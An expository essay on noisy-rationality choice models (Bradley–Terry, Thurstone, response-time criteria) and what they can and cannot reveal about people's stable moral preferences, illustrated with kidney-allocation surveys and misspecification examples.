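# Inferring stable moral preferences from pairwise judgements with noisy-rationality models

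## Noisy-rationality models and what they assume

Noisy-rationality models are statistical models of choice in which a person tends to pick the option they value more but sometimes errs at random, less often when the difference in value is larger. Psychologists built the first of them in the 1920s to measure sensations and attitudes. Machine-learning researchers now use them to estimate people's preferences from their choices, and some have applied them to moral questions, such as which patient should get a scarce organ or whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash. These researchers hope to learn a person's moral preferences from a manageable number of answers and then have software apply those preferences to new cases. This only makes sense if the preferences are stable, meaning roughly that the person would give the same verdicts if somebody asked again, changed the order of the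 questions or added other options.

### One kidney question

Two patients need a kidney transplant and only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependant. Who should receive the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on an online survey platform for pairwise judgements, meaning judgements about which of two options is morally better or should be chosen. In their first study, people chose between patients who differed in expected life gained, child dependants, past drinking and past serious crimes.

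A learner, meaning the researcher or program that draws conclusions from the answers, can infer little from one such judgement alone. The aim is to find the trade-off behind it, such as how many years of life count for as much as one dependant. With four facts per patient and three possible values for each, there are 6,561 possible comparisons, and the second study, with five facts, allowed 5.76 million. Participants answered 60 questions per session. If the learner can work out how much each fact matters to a participant, it can calculate that participant's remaining answers.

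*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied such calculations to kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. When several sets tied, Freedman and colleagues broke the tie with scores they had estimated from survey answers. They tested this only in simulation.

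### The Bradley–Terry model

The learner first assumes that the person assigns each patient a single number, called utility (or reward in machine-learning papers). Suppose one person's utility is 0.1 for each life-year gained plus 0.5 for each dependant. Patient A then has utility 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 and Patient B has 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 = 1.5. A's utility is 0.5 higher, so a person who chose without error would always pick A.

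The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability instead. It works through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour A. The model sets the log-odds equal to the difference in utility times a constant, β:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \beta\,[U(A)-U(B)]$$

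Solving for the probability gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[U(A)-U(B)]}}$$

The link function turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. Here it is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest where the two utilities are equal.

The rationality parameter β controls how reliably a person picks the option with higher utility. With β = 1, the person in the example picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62% of the time. With β = 4, the exponent becomes −2 and the probability rises to 88%. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, however much better A is, and at very large values the person almost never errs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many machine-learning papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Choices depend only on β times the utilities, so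 doubling β and halving the utilities produces no change that a learner could observe.

Statisticians often write the same model with positive strengths in place of utilities, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out both forms. A patient's strength is e^(β × utility), and the chance of choosing A is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. At β = 1, the strengths are 7.39 and 4.48, so the chance of choosing A is again 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 62%.

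### From choices back to weights

Fitting uses the same formula to estimate the weights from the person's choices. Suppose the learner does not know the weights 0.1 and 0.5, but has asked the person to choose between A and B 100 times, and the person chose A 62 times. The log-odds are ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Patient A has ten more life-years and one dependant fewer, so if β is 1, ten times the weight on a life-year minus the weight on a dependant is about 0.49. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, so the learner needs a second comparison. Suppose two patients have one dependant each, and one would gain 15 years while the other would gain 10. If the person picks the 15-year patient 62 times in 100, five times the weight on a life-year is about 0.49, so that weight is about 0.1. The first equation then gives a weight of about 0.5 on a dependant.

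Real surveys seldom repeat a question so often, and they usually contain many more questions than weights, so no weights match every frequency exactly. The standard remedy is maximum likelihood. For any candidate weights, the learner computes the probability of each answer that the person actually gave, multiplies these probabilities together, and looks for the weights that make the product largest. Write w for the list of weights and d_k for the chosen patient's features minus the rejected patient's features in question k. Taking logarithms and setting β to 1, the quantity to maximise is

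$$\ell(w)=\sum_k \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot d_k}}$$

Each answer shifts the weights to give the chosen patient a higher utility, and the shift is largest for the answers that the current weights make least likely.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the resulting compromise with an invented case of three patients and 100 judgements per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply win rates of 64%, 71% and 59%. All three rates are slightly off because the model has only two free numbers to fit three frequencies (the remaining strength only fixes the scale). The totals do agree, however. Patient a wins 135 of 200 comparisons, and the fitted strengths also imply 135. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that requiring observed and expected wins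 to agree in this way is enough to determine the Bradley–Terry formula, provided that the model otherwise assumes as little as possible (has maximum entropy).

Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people about all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles and pooled the 8,092 answers. Their probabilities therefore describe a participant drawn at random, and disagreement between people counts as noise. Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate weights for each participant, so the noise reflects each person's own inconsistency.

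The method needs some inconsistency in the answers to work. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite strengths: however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other at least once. If a person ranks the eight profiles and answers each of the 28 questions once, exactly in line with the ranking, the top profile never loses, so the likelihood keeps rising as its strength goes to infinity. The learner infers the sizes of the utility gaps from the rate of errors, so it can recover only the order of the profiles from answers without errors.

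A learner can also start with probabilities over possible utilities and update them by Bayes' rule, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes. For example, the learner might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that a person's weight on a dependant is 0.5 or that it is 1.5. If it is 1.5, Patient B has utility 2.5 and leads A by 0.5. When the person picks B, the probability of the higher weight rises from 50% to 62% if the learner assumes β = 1, and to 88% if it assumes β = 4. The assumed β therefore also determines how strongly a single answer counts as evidence. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistaken choices as strong evidence.

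Fitting a noisy-rationality model produces the same kind of output, a list of weights, whether or not the person chooses in the way the model describes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no utilities reproduce the true choice frequencies, maximum likelihood still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to those frequencies, with pairs that are compared more often counting more.

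### Where the models come from

Noisy-rationality models build on *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He supposed that each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting or a shade of grey, causes a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever specimen produced the stronger one at the time. In Hamilton and colleagues' modern notation, each option has a true strength plus a random term, and the observer prefers the option with the larger sum. Thurstone gave the random term a normal distribution, which makes the link function a probit curve (the cumulative normal curve) instead of a logistic one.

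In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone applied the method to morals by measuring how serious several hundred students judged various crimes to be. In 1931 he had 240 children compare 13 kinds of delinquency in pairs and say which in each pair deserved heavier punishment. About a week later he showed them a film about a gambler's life and had them repeat the comparisons. According to the note *Thurstone, 1931, Fig. 20. Seriousness of delinquencies*, the scale as a whole functioned differently in the two rounds.

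Thurstone did not regard variation in the answers as error. He wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that a judgement of this kind has no objective criterion of correctness, and that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". He also allowed each option its own amount of variation, the discriminal dispersion. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called it useful for describing how ambiguous or stable an option is for the observer. A model with a single β cannot represent these differences between options.

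Hamilton and colleagues trace the separate history of the logistic version. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. It also follows from Thurstone's approach if the random terms have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises when a sensation reflects the largest of many small stimuli. Both versions are random utility models, in which each choice maximises utility plus a random term, and they usually fit data about equally well.

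Computer scientists came to these models through inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the goal behind observed behaviour. Early versions assumed that the behaviour was optimal. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups, including Ziebart and colleagues (2008), replaced that assumption with Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its utility. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

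In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the Bradley–Terry model at scale. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their preferences, and used it to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Jeon and colleagues extended the same formula to many other kinds of behaviour, including switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it run. Developers of language models now routinely fit Bradley–Terry rewards to people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

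### What the models take for granted

A learner who fits the model to moral judgements relies on five assumptions.

1. Each option has one utility. Every consideration has to come down to a single number, in most applications a weighted sum of features like the one in the kidney example. It follows that log-odds add up. If someone favours A over B with log-odds of 0.5 and B over C with log-odds of 0.5, they must favour A over C with log-odds of 1, which is 73% of the time.

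2. Other options make no difference. Let a third patient, C, with the same utility as B, compete for the kidney. At β = 1 the person now picks A 45% of the time and B 27% of the time, but the odds between A and B remain 1.65 to 1, exactly as before.

3. Every question has an answer. The formula allows for A and for B, and for nothing else. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which they counted as half a vote for each, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case they threw the comparison out. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a single utility scale cannot represent someone who has no settled ranking of two options.

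4. Errors depend only on the difference in utility. Patient A leads Patient B by 0.5 after a real trade-off between years and dependants. The 15-year patient in the fitting example also leads by 0.5, over someone who has the same number of dependants and would simply gain less. The model predicts the same 38% error rate for both questions, although hardly anyone would hesitate over the easier one. Christiano and colleagues met a related problem: people make some mistakes however large the difference. They therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the probability of the better option at 95%.

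5. Utility and β stay fixed. The person must bring the same weights and the same reliability to the last question as to the first, and to next week's session as to today's. Most surveys of moral preferences question each person only once, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, and a single session cannot reveal whether the answers would hold on another day.

### Four senses of a stable preference

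A moral preference can be stable in four different ways, and success in one does not imply success in another.

The simplest kind of stability is giving the same answer each time a question is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues call this response stability and measure it as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten sessions scores 80%. With two options, the lowest possible score is 50%.

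The fitted weights can also stay the same over time. To check this, a learner fits the model separately to the answers from different sessions. Boerstler and colleagues measure model stability, which is how often two models of one person pick the same patient across all possible comparisons. Answers can vary even when the weights are constant, as with the person in the example, who at β = 1 gives the less frequent answer 38% of the time. A change in the weights may also leave the answers unchanged. If the weight on a dependant rises from 0.5 to 0.9, Patient A still leads by 2.0 to 1.9, and someone with a very large β will go on choosing A. Had Patient B stood to gain 12 years instead of 10, the same shift would have raised B from 1.7 to 2.1 and put B ahead.

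Preferences can also be stable or unstable under irrelevant changes of presentation, such as which patient appears on the left. Someone who picks the left-hand patient whenever a case seems close will give the same answers every time if the layout stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features between repetitions, so their measure reflects both the passage of time and the change in layout, and a low score does not by itself show which was responsible. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the profiles for half of their participants. This balances out any preference for the top of the screen in the pooled result, but it does not show whether any one participant would have answered differently with the order reversed.

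In the most demanding sense, a moral preference is stable if the person would stand by the judgement after thinking through the reasons and learning the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, which suggests that a quick survey answer may be provisional. Freedman and colleagues included skin cancer in remission as a feature in their survey, and they remark that whoever sets real priorities should be able to ask an expert about the prognosis. A respondent might give such patients lower priority, with the same weight in every session and layout, but drop the view on hearing that the prognosis is good. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues had participants confirm each choice and let them go back, which catches accidental choices but supplies no new reasons. Someone clicking through sixty questions in a sitting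 can also give erratic answers about a conviction that would survive reflection.

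## What choice frequencies reveal about a moral utility

Even unlimited answers would leave some facts about a person's utilities undetermined. This would be true even if the person chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes and never tired or remembered an earlier answer, so that a learner could repeat every kidney question until it had the exact probability of every choice.

### Shift and scale

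Adding 10 to every patient's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Patient A rises from 2.0 to 12.0 and Patient B from 1.5 to 11.5, so A still leads by 0.5 and the person still picks A 62% of the time at β = 1. Choices between patients therefore don't determine where zero lies on the utility scale. A learner cannot infer from them whether the person thinks both patients have a strong claim to treatment or neither does, unless the survey also includes the option of treating nobody. The constant can even differ between groups of options that the survey never compares. If the survey includes pairs of kidney patients and pairs of liver patients but no mixed pairs, adding the same amount to every liver patient's utility doesn't change any predicted choice frequency.

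The scale of the utility is also arbitrary, since doubling β offsets halving the weights. We can infer from choice frequencies that one dependant counts for as much as five life-years, but not how large either weight is. Someone who picks Patient A 88% of the time may therefore care four times as much about the difference between the patients as someone who picks A 62% of the time, or may care equally and answer more carefully. If software adds up the fitted utilities of many people, careful respondents will have more influence than careless ones with the same values.

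The same ambiguity affects comparisons between sessions. If all of a person's fitted weights halve from one week to the next, the person may hold the same moral view but have paid less attention. Boerstler and colleagues' measure of model stability avoids this problem because halving every weight doesn't change which options a model picks.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding results for machine learning. It works out which reward functions over sequences of events would generate identical data, even if the data were infinite. If people compare complete sequences with Boltzmann noise and a known β, their comparisons determine the reward up to changes that add the same constant to every sequence's total (rewards for events that can never happen also remain undetermined). If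 people can also compare fragments of sequences, including an empty fragment worth nothing, the empty fragment fixes the zero point, so the constant is determined too. The comparisons determine the reward's scale only because β is assumed to be known.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the utility. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for an application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same output. When the application is choosing which of two patients gets a kidney, any shift or change of scale is tolerable because the same patient still ranks higher. When the application adds up utilities across people, shifts are tolerable if everyone ranks the same set of patients, but a separate change of scale for each person is not.

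### Order and strength

Someone who errs in the way the model describes would reveal more about their moral utility than someone who never errs. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave strictly less ambiguity than errorless ones. They add that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference in value, as Boltzmann noise does.

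If Patient D would gain 5 years and has one dependant, the utilities of A, B and D in the running example are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. A person with these utilities who makes no errors would answer exactly like one with utilities of 2.0, 1.9 and 0. The difference doesn't matter when allocating one kidney, but it can when outcomes are uncertain, as when one plan is certain to benefit B and another has a 50% chance of benefiting A and a 50% chance of benefiting D. Both plans have an expected utility of 1.5 under the first set of utilities, but under the second the certain plan has 1.9 and the uncertain one 1.0.

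A learner can infer more from errorless answers if it assumes that utility is a weighted sum. If a person picks six extra life-years over a dependant but picks the dependant over four extra life-years, one dependant must be worth between four and six years, and more questions would narrow the range. How much a preference order reveals about utility thus depends on how the options are constructed, and Skalse and colleagues likewise find that it depends on the environment. In some environments the order determines the rewards up to scale, while in others it permits any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and maps zero to zero. If the learner instead gives each profile a separate utility, with no formula relating them, errorless choices reveal only the order of those utilities.

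Any further claim about the strength of a preference then comes from the link function. Suppose a person picks A over B 62% of the time and A over another patient 94% of the time. The table shows the utility gaps these frequencies imply under three link functions: the logistic curve, Thurstone's probit curve, and the logistic curve with the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

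| Link function | Gap implied by 62% | Gap implied by 94% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.49 | 2.75 | 5.6 |
| Probit | 0.31 | 1.55 | 5.1 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 0.55 | 4.49 | 8.2 |

All three curves fit both frequencies exactly, but the second preference is five times as strong as the first on one curve and eight times as strong on another. With more patients, the learner could check whether the gaps add up, since the gap between A and D should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and D. But this check relies on the assumption that the same curve applies to every pair, so it cannot test that assumption on its own.

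Another way to measure strength of preference is to ask about gambles. If people choose between lotteries over outcomes by comparing expected utility, their choices determine the utilities up to a shift and a change of scale, even if the choices contain no noise. Skalse and colleagues extend this result, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, to rewards. The method replaces an assumption about errors with one about attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with patients' lives may refuse a lottery for that reason, and the learner would wrongly treat the refusal as evidence of how much each patient's benefit is worth.

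### Why the learner has to assume the noise

Even the inferred direction of a preference depends on an assumption about noise. Suppose A's true advantage over B is 0.2. Noise adds 2.1 to that advantage on 30% of occasions and subtracts 0.9 on the other 70%. The noise averages zero, because 0.3 × 2.1 and 0.7 × 0.9 are both 0.63. A is therefore ahead by 2.3 on 30% of occasions and behind by 0.7 on the rest, so the person picks A only 30% of the time. A learner who fits the Bradley–Terry model computes ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 and concludes that B is better by 0.85. Repeating the question makes the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

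Such a person is plausible. On most days they might think first of B's child and slightly favour B, while on some days the thought of ten more years of life might make the case for A seem overwhelming.

In general, choice frequencies alone reveal no preference if the noise can have any shape, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell*. They describe this result as well known to specialists but seldom stated. The frequency of choosing A shows only how often A's momentary advantage is above zero. They define the preference as the average of that advantage, which can be positive even if most of the values are negative.

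In their own example, a person chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units, and the person's attitude to risk varies evenly over a range from one occasion to the next. The person takes the safe option 60% of the time, even though the gamble has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. This happens because the attitude to risk enters the utility as an exponent, so a shift towards risk-taking raises the value of the gamble by more than an equal shift towards caution lowers it. They also cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who found in real data that departures from expected-utility theory were supported when they assumed equal noise in all questions, but were not needed when they let the noise vary.

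One could argue that a person who picks B seven times in ten simply prefers B. This defines the preference by the majority of the person's verdicts instead of by the average strength behind them. For choices about money, the average has a clear rationale, since economists want to use the underlying utility to evaluate policies. I see no comparable agreement about moral judgements. A person might regard the rarer but more forceful verdict as a lapse into sentiment or as the moment they saw clearly, and the choice frequencies would be the same in either case.

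### Response times in place of assumptions

If the learner also records how long each answer takes, some preferences become identifiable without any assumption about the shape of the noise. This assumes that people decide quickly when one option seems far better and slowly when the two seem close, so a quick answer suggests that one option seemed much better at that moment.

Let p be the probability of choosing A. Let F_A(t) be the share of the A answers that arrive within t seconds, and F_B(t) the same share for the B answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's utility is at least as high as B's if

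$$F_B(t)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t)\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0,$$

and strictly higher if the inequality is also strict at some t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading. Stop the clock at any moment and count the answers so far: A must never be behind.

The proof turns times into advantages. Write V for A's momentary advantage. Every deadline t corresponds to some size v, such that the A answers before the deadline come from occasions when V was above v, and the B answers from occasions when V was below −v. If A is never behind in the count, then advantages beyond v are at least as common as disadvantages beyond v, whatever v is. The average advantage is

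$$U(A)-U(B)=\int_0^\infty\big[P(V>v)-P(V<-v)\big]\,dv,$$

and no part of this integral can be negative.

In the skewed example, suppose an answer takes 7 seconds divided by the size of the momentary advantage. The A answers then take about 3 seconds and the B answers 10. In every hundred trials, A leads by 30 to 0 after 5 seconds, but B leads by 70 to 30 at the end. Neither patient leads throughout, so the criterion is inconclusive. (Strictly, the theorem requires noise without gaps between its possible values, but spreading a little probability over the gap would not change this outcome.) The learner avoids wrongly concluding that B is better, but does not learn that A is. Because the preferred option cannot trail in the final count, the criterion can confirm a majority or leave the question open, but never overturn a majority. If the frequencies are exactly equal, consistently faster A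 answers reveal a preference for A.

Response times also add something if the learner is willing to assume more about the noise, as the table shows.

| Assumption about the noise | What choice frequencies reveal | What response times add |
|---|---|---|
| It averages zero | Nothing | The direction of a preference, when the condition holds |
| It is also symmetric for each pair | The direction for every pair in the survey | The direction for some pairs outside the survey |
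| It also has the same shape for all pairs | The order of any two options that people compared with a common third | The exact choice probability for those two options |
| It follows a known curve, such as the logistic | The sizes of the gaps, and probabilities for pairs outside the survey | Nothing further if choice data are plentiful |

To illustrate the third row, suppose a person picks A over D 80% of the time and B over D 62.5% of the time, and the learner wants to predict the choice between A and B. The learner first finds the time by which 80% of the B-over-D answers had arrived, where 80% comes from 1/(2 × 0.625). If that time is 9 seconds, and 85% of the A-over-D answers had arrived by then, the person should pick A over B with probability 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 71% from the same choices. Repeated questions about A and B could show which prediction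 is closer, and so test the logistic curve.

All of these results require response time to fall steadily as the momentary difference in utility grows, approaching zero for huge differences and increasing without limit for tiny ones. Response time must also depend only on the size of the difference, not on which option is ahead. The learner need not know the exact form of this relationship. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite evidence for it from studies in which people judged which of two numbers was larger, chose between colours, or chose between sums of money that differed in timing or risk.

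They also checked the criterion against standard models. It recovers every preference correctly from data generated by any symmetric random utility model that meets these timing requirements, including versions of Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model. The same holds for drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. A learner who assumes the logistic curve therefore loses no information about the direction of preferences by using the criterion, at least with unlimited data. The journal version, *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" from applying the tools. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) extends the approach to surveys, using response times to infer groups' preferences and rank their strength, and applies it to socio-economic questions in large representative samples.

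### Speed and moral judgement

No published study appears to have applied the theorem to one person's moral pairwise judgements. The nearest work concerns social preferences, or how people weigh their own interests against those of others. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers can learn about another person's social preferences from how quickly that person decides, without seeing the choices. *It's not all about choices* argues that choices alone reveal little about how strong such a preference is, and that response times can provide the missing information. Both papers suggest that decision speed carries information about values, but neither establishes the exact relationship that the theorem requires.

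That relationship may not hold in moral cases. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man onto the track. People who favour pushing usually take longer to answer than people who oppose it. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this with a two-systems model, in which the rule against pushing comes to mind first and people must reflect to override it. If he is right, a slow answer in favour of pushing may come from a large advantage that took time to work out. Speed would then depend on which option has the advantage as well as on the size of that advantage, and the theorem would no longer apply.

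The evidence for such an asymmetry is disputed. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) considers an alternative that does not require it. The Rasch model has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry, but the log-odds of an answer equal the difference between a number for the person and a number for the dilemma. On this kind of account, people can be slow to endorse pushing because they find the choice nearly balanced. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* reports a study that tracked mouse movements for signs of an emotional response followed by an override. The study reproduced the usual choices and response times, but the movements did not show the predicted sequence.

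Practical obstacles would remain even if Greene were wrong. The criterion needs the whole distribution of response times for one question, so the same person has to answer it many times, and after a few repetitions their speed may reflect memory. Moral scenarios also take time to read, and participants who skip the reading will answer fast without having a strong preference. Boerstler and colleagues recorded response times in their kidney studies, but a few repetitions per question cannot establish that one answer leads at every deadline.

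### The closest fit to a person the model does not describe

Most learners skip all this and assume the logistic curve. The assumption will be wrong to some degree for every real person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model of human behaviour free of all error unattainable in practice, and they ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer mostly accurate preferences. (Learning the person's errors and values together from the same choices runs into an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann.)

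Part of the answer is the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues that fitting returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Let p be the true probability of choosing the first option in a pair, q the fitted probability, and s the share of survey questions devoted to that pair. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises

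$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} s\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

If some set of utilities reproduces all the true choice probabilities, the fit recovers those probabilities for every pair in the survey. Otherwise, the fit trades off errors between pairs, and the trade-off depends on which questions the designer chose.

A person might find patient A hard to compare with B and D, but pick A more often than not, 55% of the time over B and 60% of the time over D. Choosing between B and D is easy because each has one dependant and B would gain five more years, so the person picks B 95% of the time. No utilities can reproduce these figures, because the odds of A over B (1.22) times the odds of B over D (19) would have to equal the odds of A over D (1.5), and the product is about 23. The next table gives the best fit for three surveys that differ only in how often they include the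 easy question.

| Choice | True frequency | Fit, all pairs equally often | Fit, B–D one-sixth as often | Fit, B–D never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 41% | 50% | 55% |
| A over D | 60% | 74% | 65% | 60% |
| B over D | 95% | 81% | 65% | 55% |

When the survey asks each question equally often, the fitted model predicts that the person will choose B over A, although the person chooses A more often. The model overestimates B's utility because the person so reliably picks B over D, which is an easy choice. If the survey leaves out that easy question, the model correctly predicts that the person will choose A over B more often, but it badly underestimates how reliably the person picks B over D.

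Two surveys with different mixtures of questions can therefore yield different utilities for a person whose choice probabilities never change, and anyone studying stability could mistake the difference for a change of mind. A survey that keeps the same mixture will return the same wrong utilities each time. High model stability therefore shows that the fit is repeatable, but the fit can still be wrong about the person's preference between A and B. The model also has a closest fit to circular judgements, and the fitted utilities hide the circularity.

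A good fit doesn't prove the model's account of choice either. Pukdee and colleagues show that comparisons take the Bradley–Terry form whenever the winning and losing options come independently from two sources. The utility of an option is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Developers of language models can produce such data by pairing the outputs of a good system with those of a bad one. The model fits these data perfectly even though nobody, in producing them, compared two utilities and made errors.

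### When small errors in the model do large damage

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far the inferred values can be from the true ones. They assume that the person has true reward parameters, which correspond to the weights in the kidney example, and that the learner estimates them by maximum likelihood with a slightly wrong model of how the person acts. They measure the error in the model by KL divergence and the error in the inferred parameters by their squared distance from the true ones.

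Their first, negative result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the inferred parameters are badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters, so it can be arbitrarily large if the candidates can be arbitrarily far apart. Every action in the data is the one this human was most likely to take, so the error does not require unusual data.

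The construction alters the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. When actions lie in a continuous range, the probability of a few isolated points can change drastically while overall behaviour stays nearly the same, but the likelihood depends on precisely those points. Hong and colleagues regard such a human as contrived and unlikely to occur.

A pairwise judgement has only two possible answers, which leaves no room for such a spike. Small errors can still badly distort the estimate when a preference is strong. Suppose A leads by 6.9, so the person would pick A 99.9% of the time, but they press the wrong key in one answer in a hundred. The frequency drops to 98.9% and the inferred lead drops to 4.5. The same rate of slips would lower the estimate of Patient A's 0.5 lead over Patient B only to about 0.49. A learner is therefore most likely to misjudge the strength of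 firm moral convictions, even though their direction is clear.

The positive result of Hong and colleagues depends on two conditions. One is that a unique set of true parameters exists and that the data could identify it. The other is strong log-concavity: as the parameters change, the logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c. Intuitively, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under these conditions,

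$$\text{expected squared error in the parameters}\le\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average KL divergence}.$$

The bound is linear in the divergence, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works, in grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. Small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, either in these simulations or with demonstrations by real people. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, so the condition can fail without any adversary.

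Moral data only partly meet the conditions. Fixing β at 1 and ignoring the constant removes the ambiguity in scale and shift, but uniqueness also requires the person to have a set of weights. Someone who judges by a rule without exceptions, or who has no settled view, has no true weights to estimate.

Log-concavity is easier to assess, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the curvature directly. If there is only one weight to estimate and the patients differ by one unit of that feature, the curvature equals the probability of choosing A times the probability of choosing B. This product is at least 0.197 if no gap in utility exceeds 1. If gaps can reach 5, it can fall to 0.0066, and the same error in the model permits a squared error 30 times as large. With several weights, no single question satisfies the condition, because one comparison gives no information about weight changes that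 cancel out between the two patients. A survey that varies all the features can supply the missing curvature across its questions, which seems to be what the argument needs. Kidney surveys with hard choices and varied patients come reasonably close to doing this, but surveys full of lopsided choices do not.

The person's actual behaviour must also satisfy log-concavity, and in this respect moral judgement may differ from a taste for chocolate. Someone who comes to care more about past drinking might at first favour patients who did not drink, then notice how harsh these verdicts have become and start to compensate for what looks like prejudice. The probability of choosing the drinker would fall and then rise as the weight on past drinking grew.

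The hardest condition to verify is that the model's error is small. This error is the divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the Bradley–Terry model would predict from their true weights, which are unknown. In the skewed example, the model predicts from A's true lead of 0.2 that the person will choose A 55% of the time, but they actually choose it 30% of the time. This divergence is large (0.13), but it doesn't show up in the data because the fitted model, with B ahead by 0.85, reproduces the 30% exactly.

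## How often people repeat their own moral judgements

Asking people the same question on several days is the most direct way to measure how noisy their moral judgements are. For pairwise judgements, the best evidence comes from three kidney surveys by overlapping teams.

### Two weeks of kidney questions

In both studies, Boerstler and colleagues invited people to ten sessions, held five days a week for two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers chose three pairs on which they expected nearly everyone to agree and three on which they expected people to disagree. They excluded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a question where one patient would lose ten years of life from the transplant. They analysed only people with at least 300 valid answers, which left 19 of the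 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second. People who stay in a study are probably more careful than people who drop out, so answers to an ordinary survey may be noisier than the ones analysed here.

The table gives the average response stability for each repeated pair.

| | Pairs chosen for agreement | Pairs chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First study (19 people) | 99.0%, 99.5%, 98.9% | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% |
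| Second study (52 people) | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

In one of the easy pairs from the second study, one patient would gain 20 years of life, could work 30 hours a week and had an elderly dependant. The other would gain 10 years, could not work, had no dependants and was more obese. They had waited equally long. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time.

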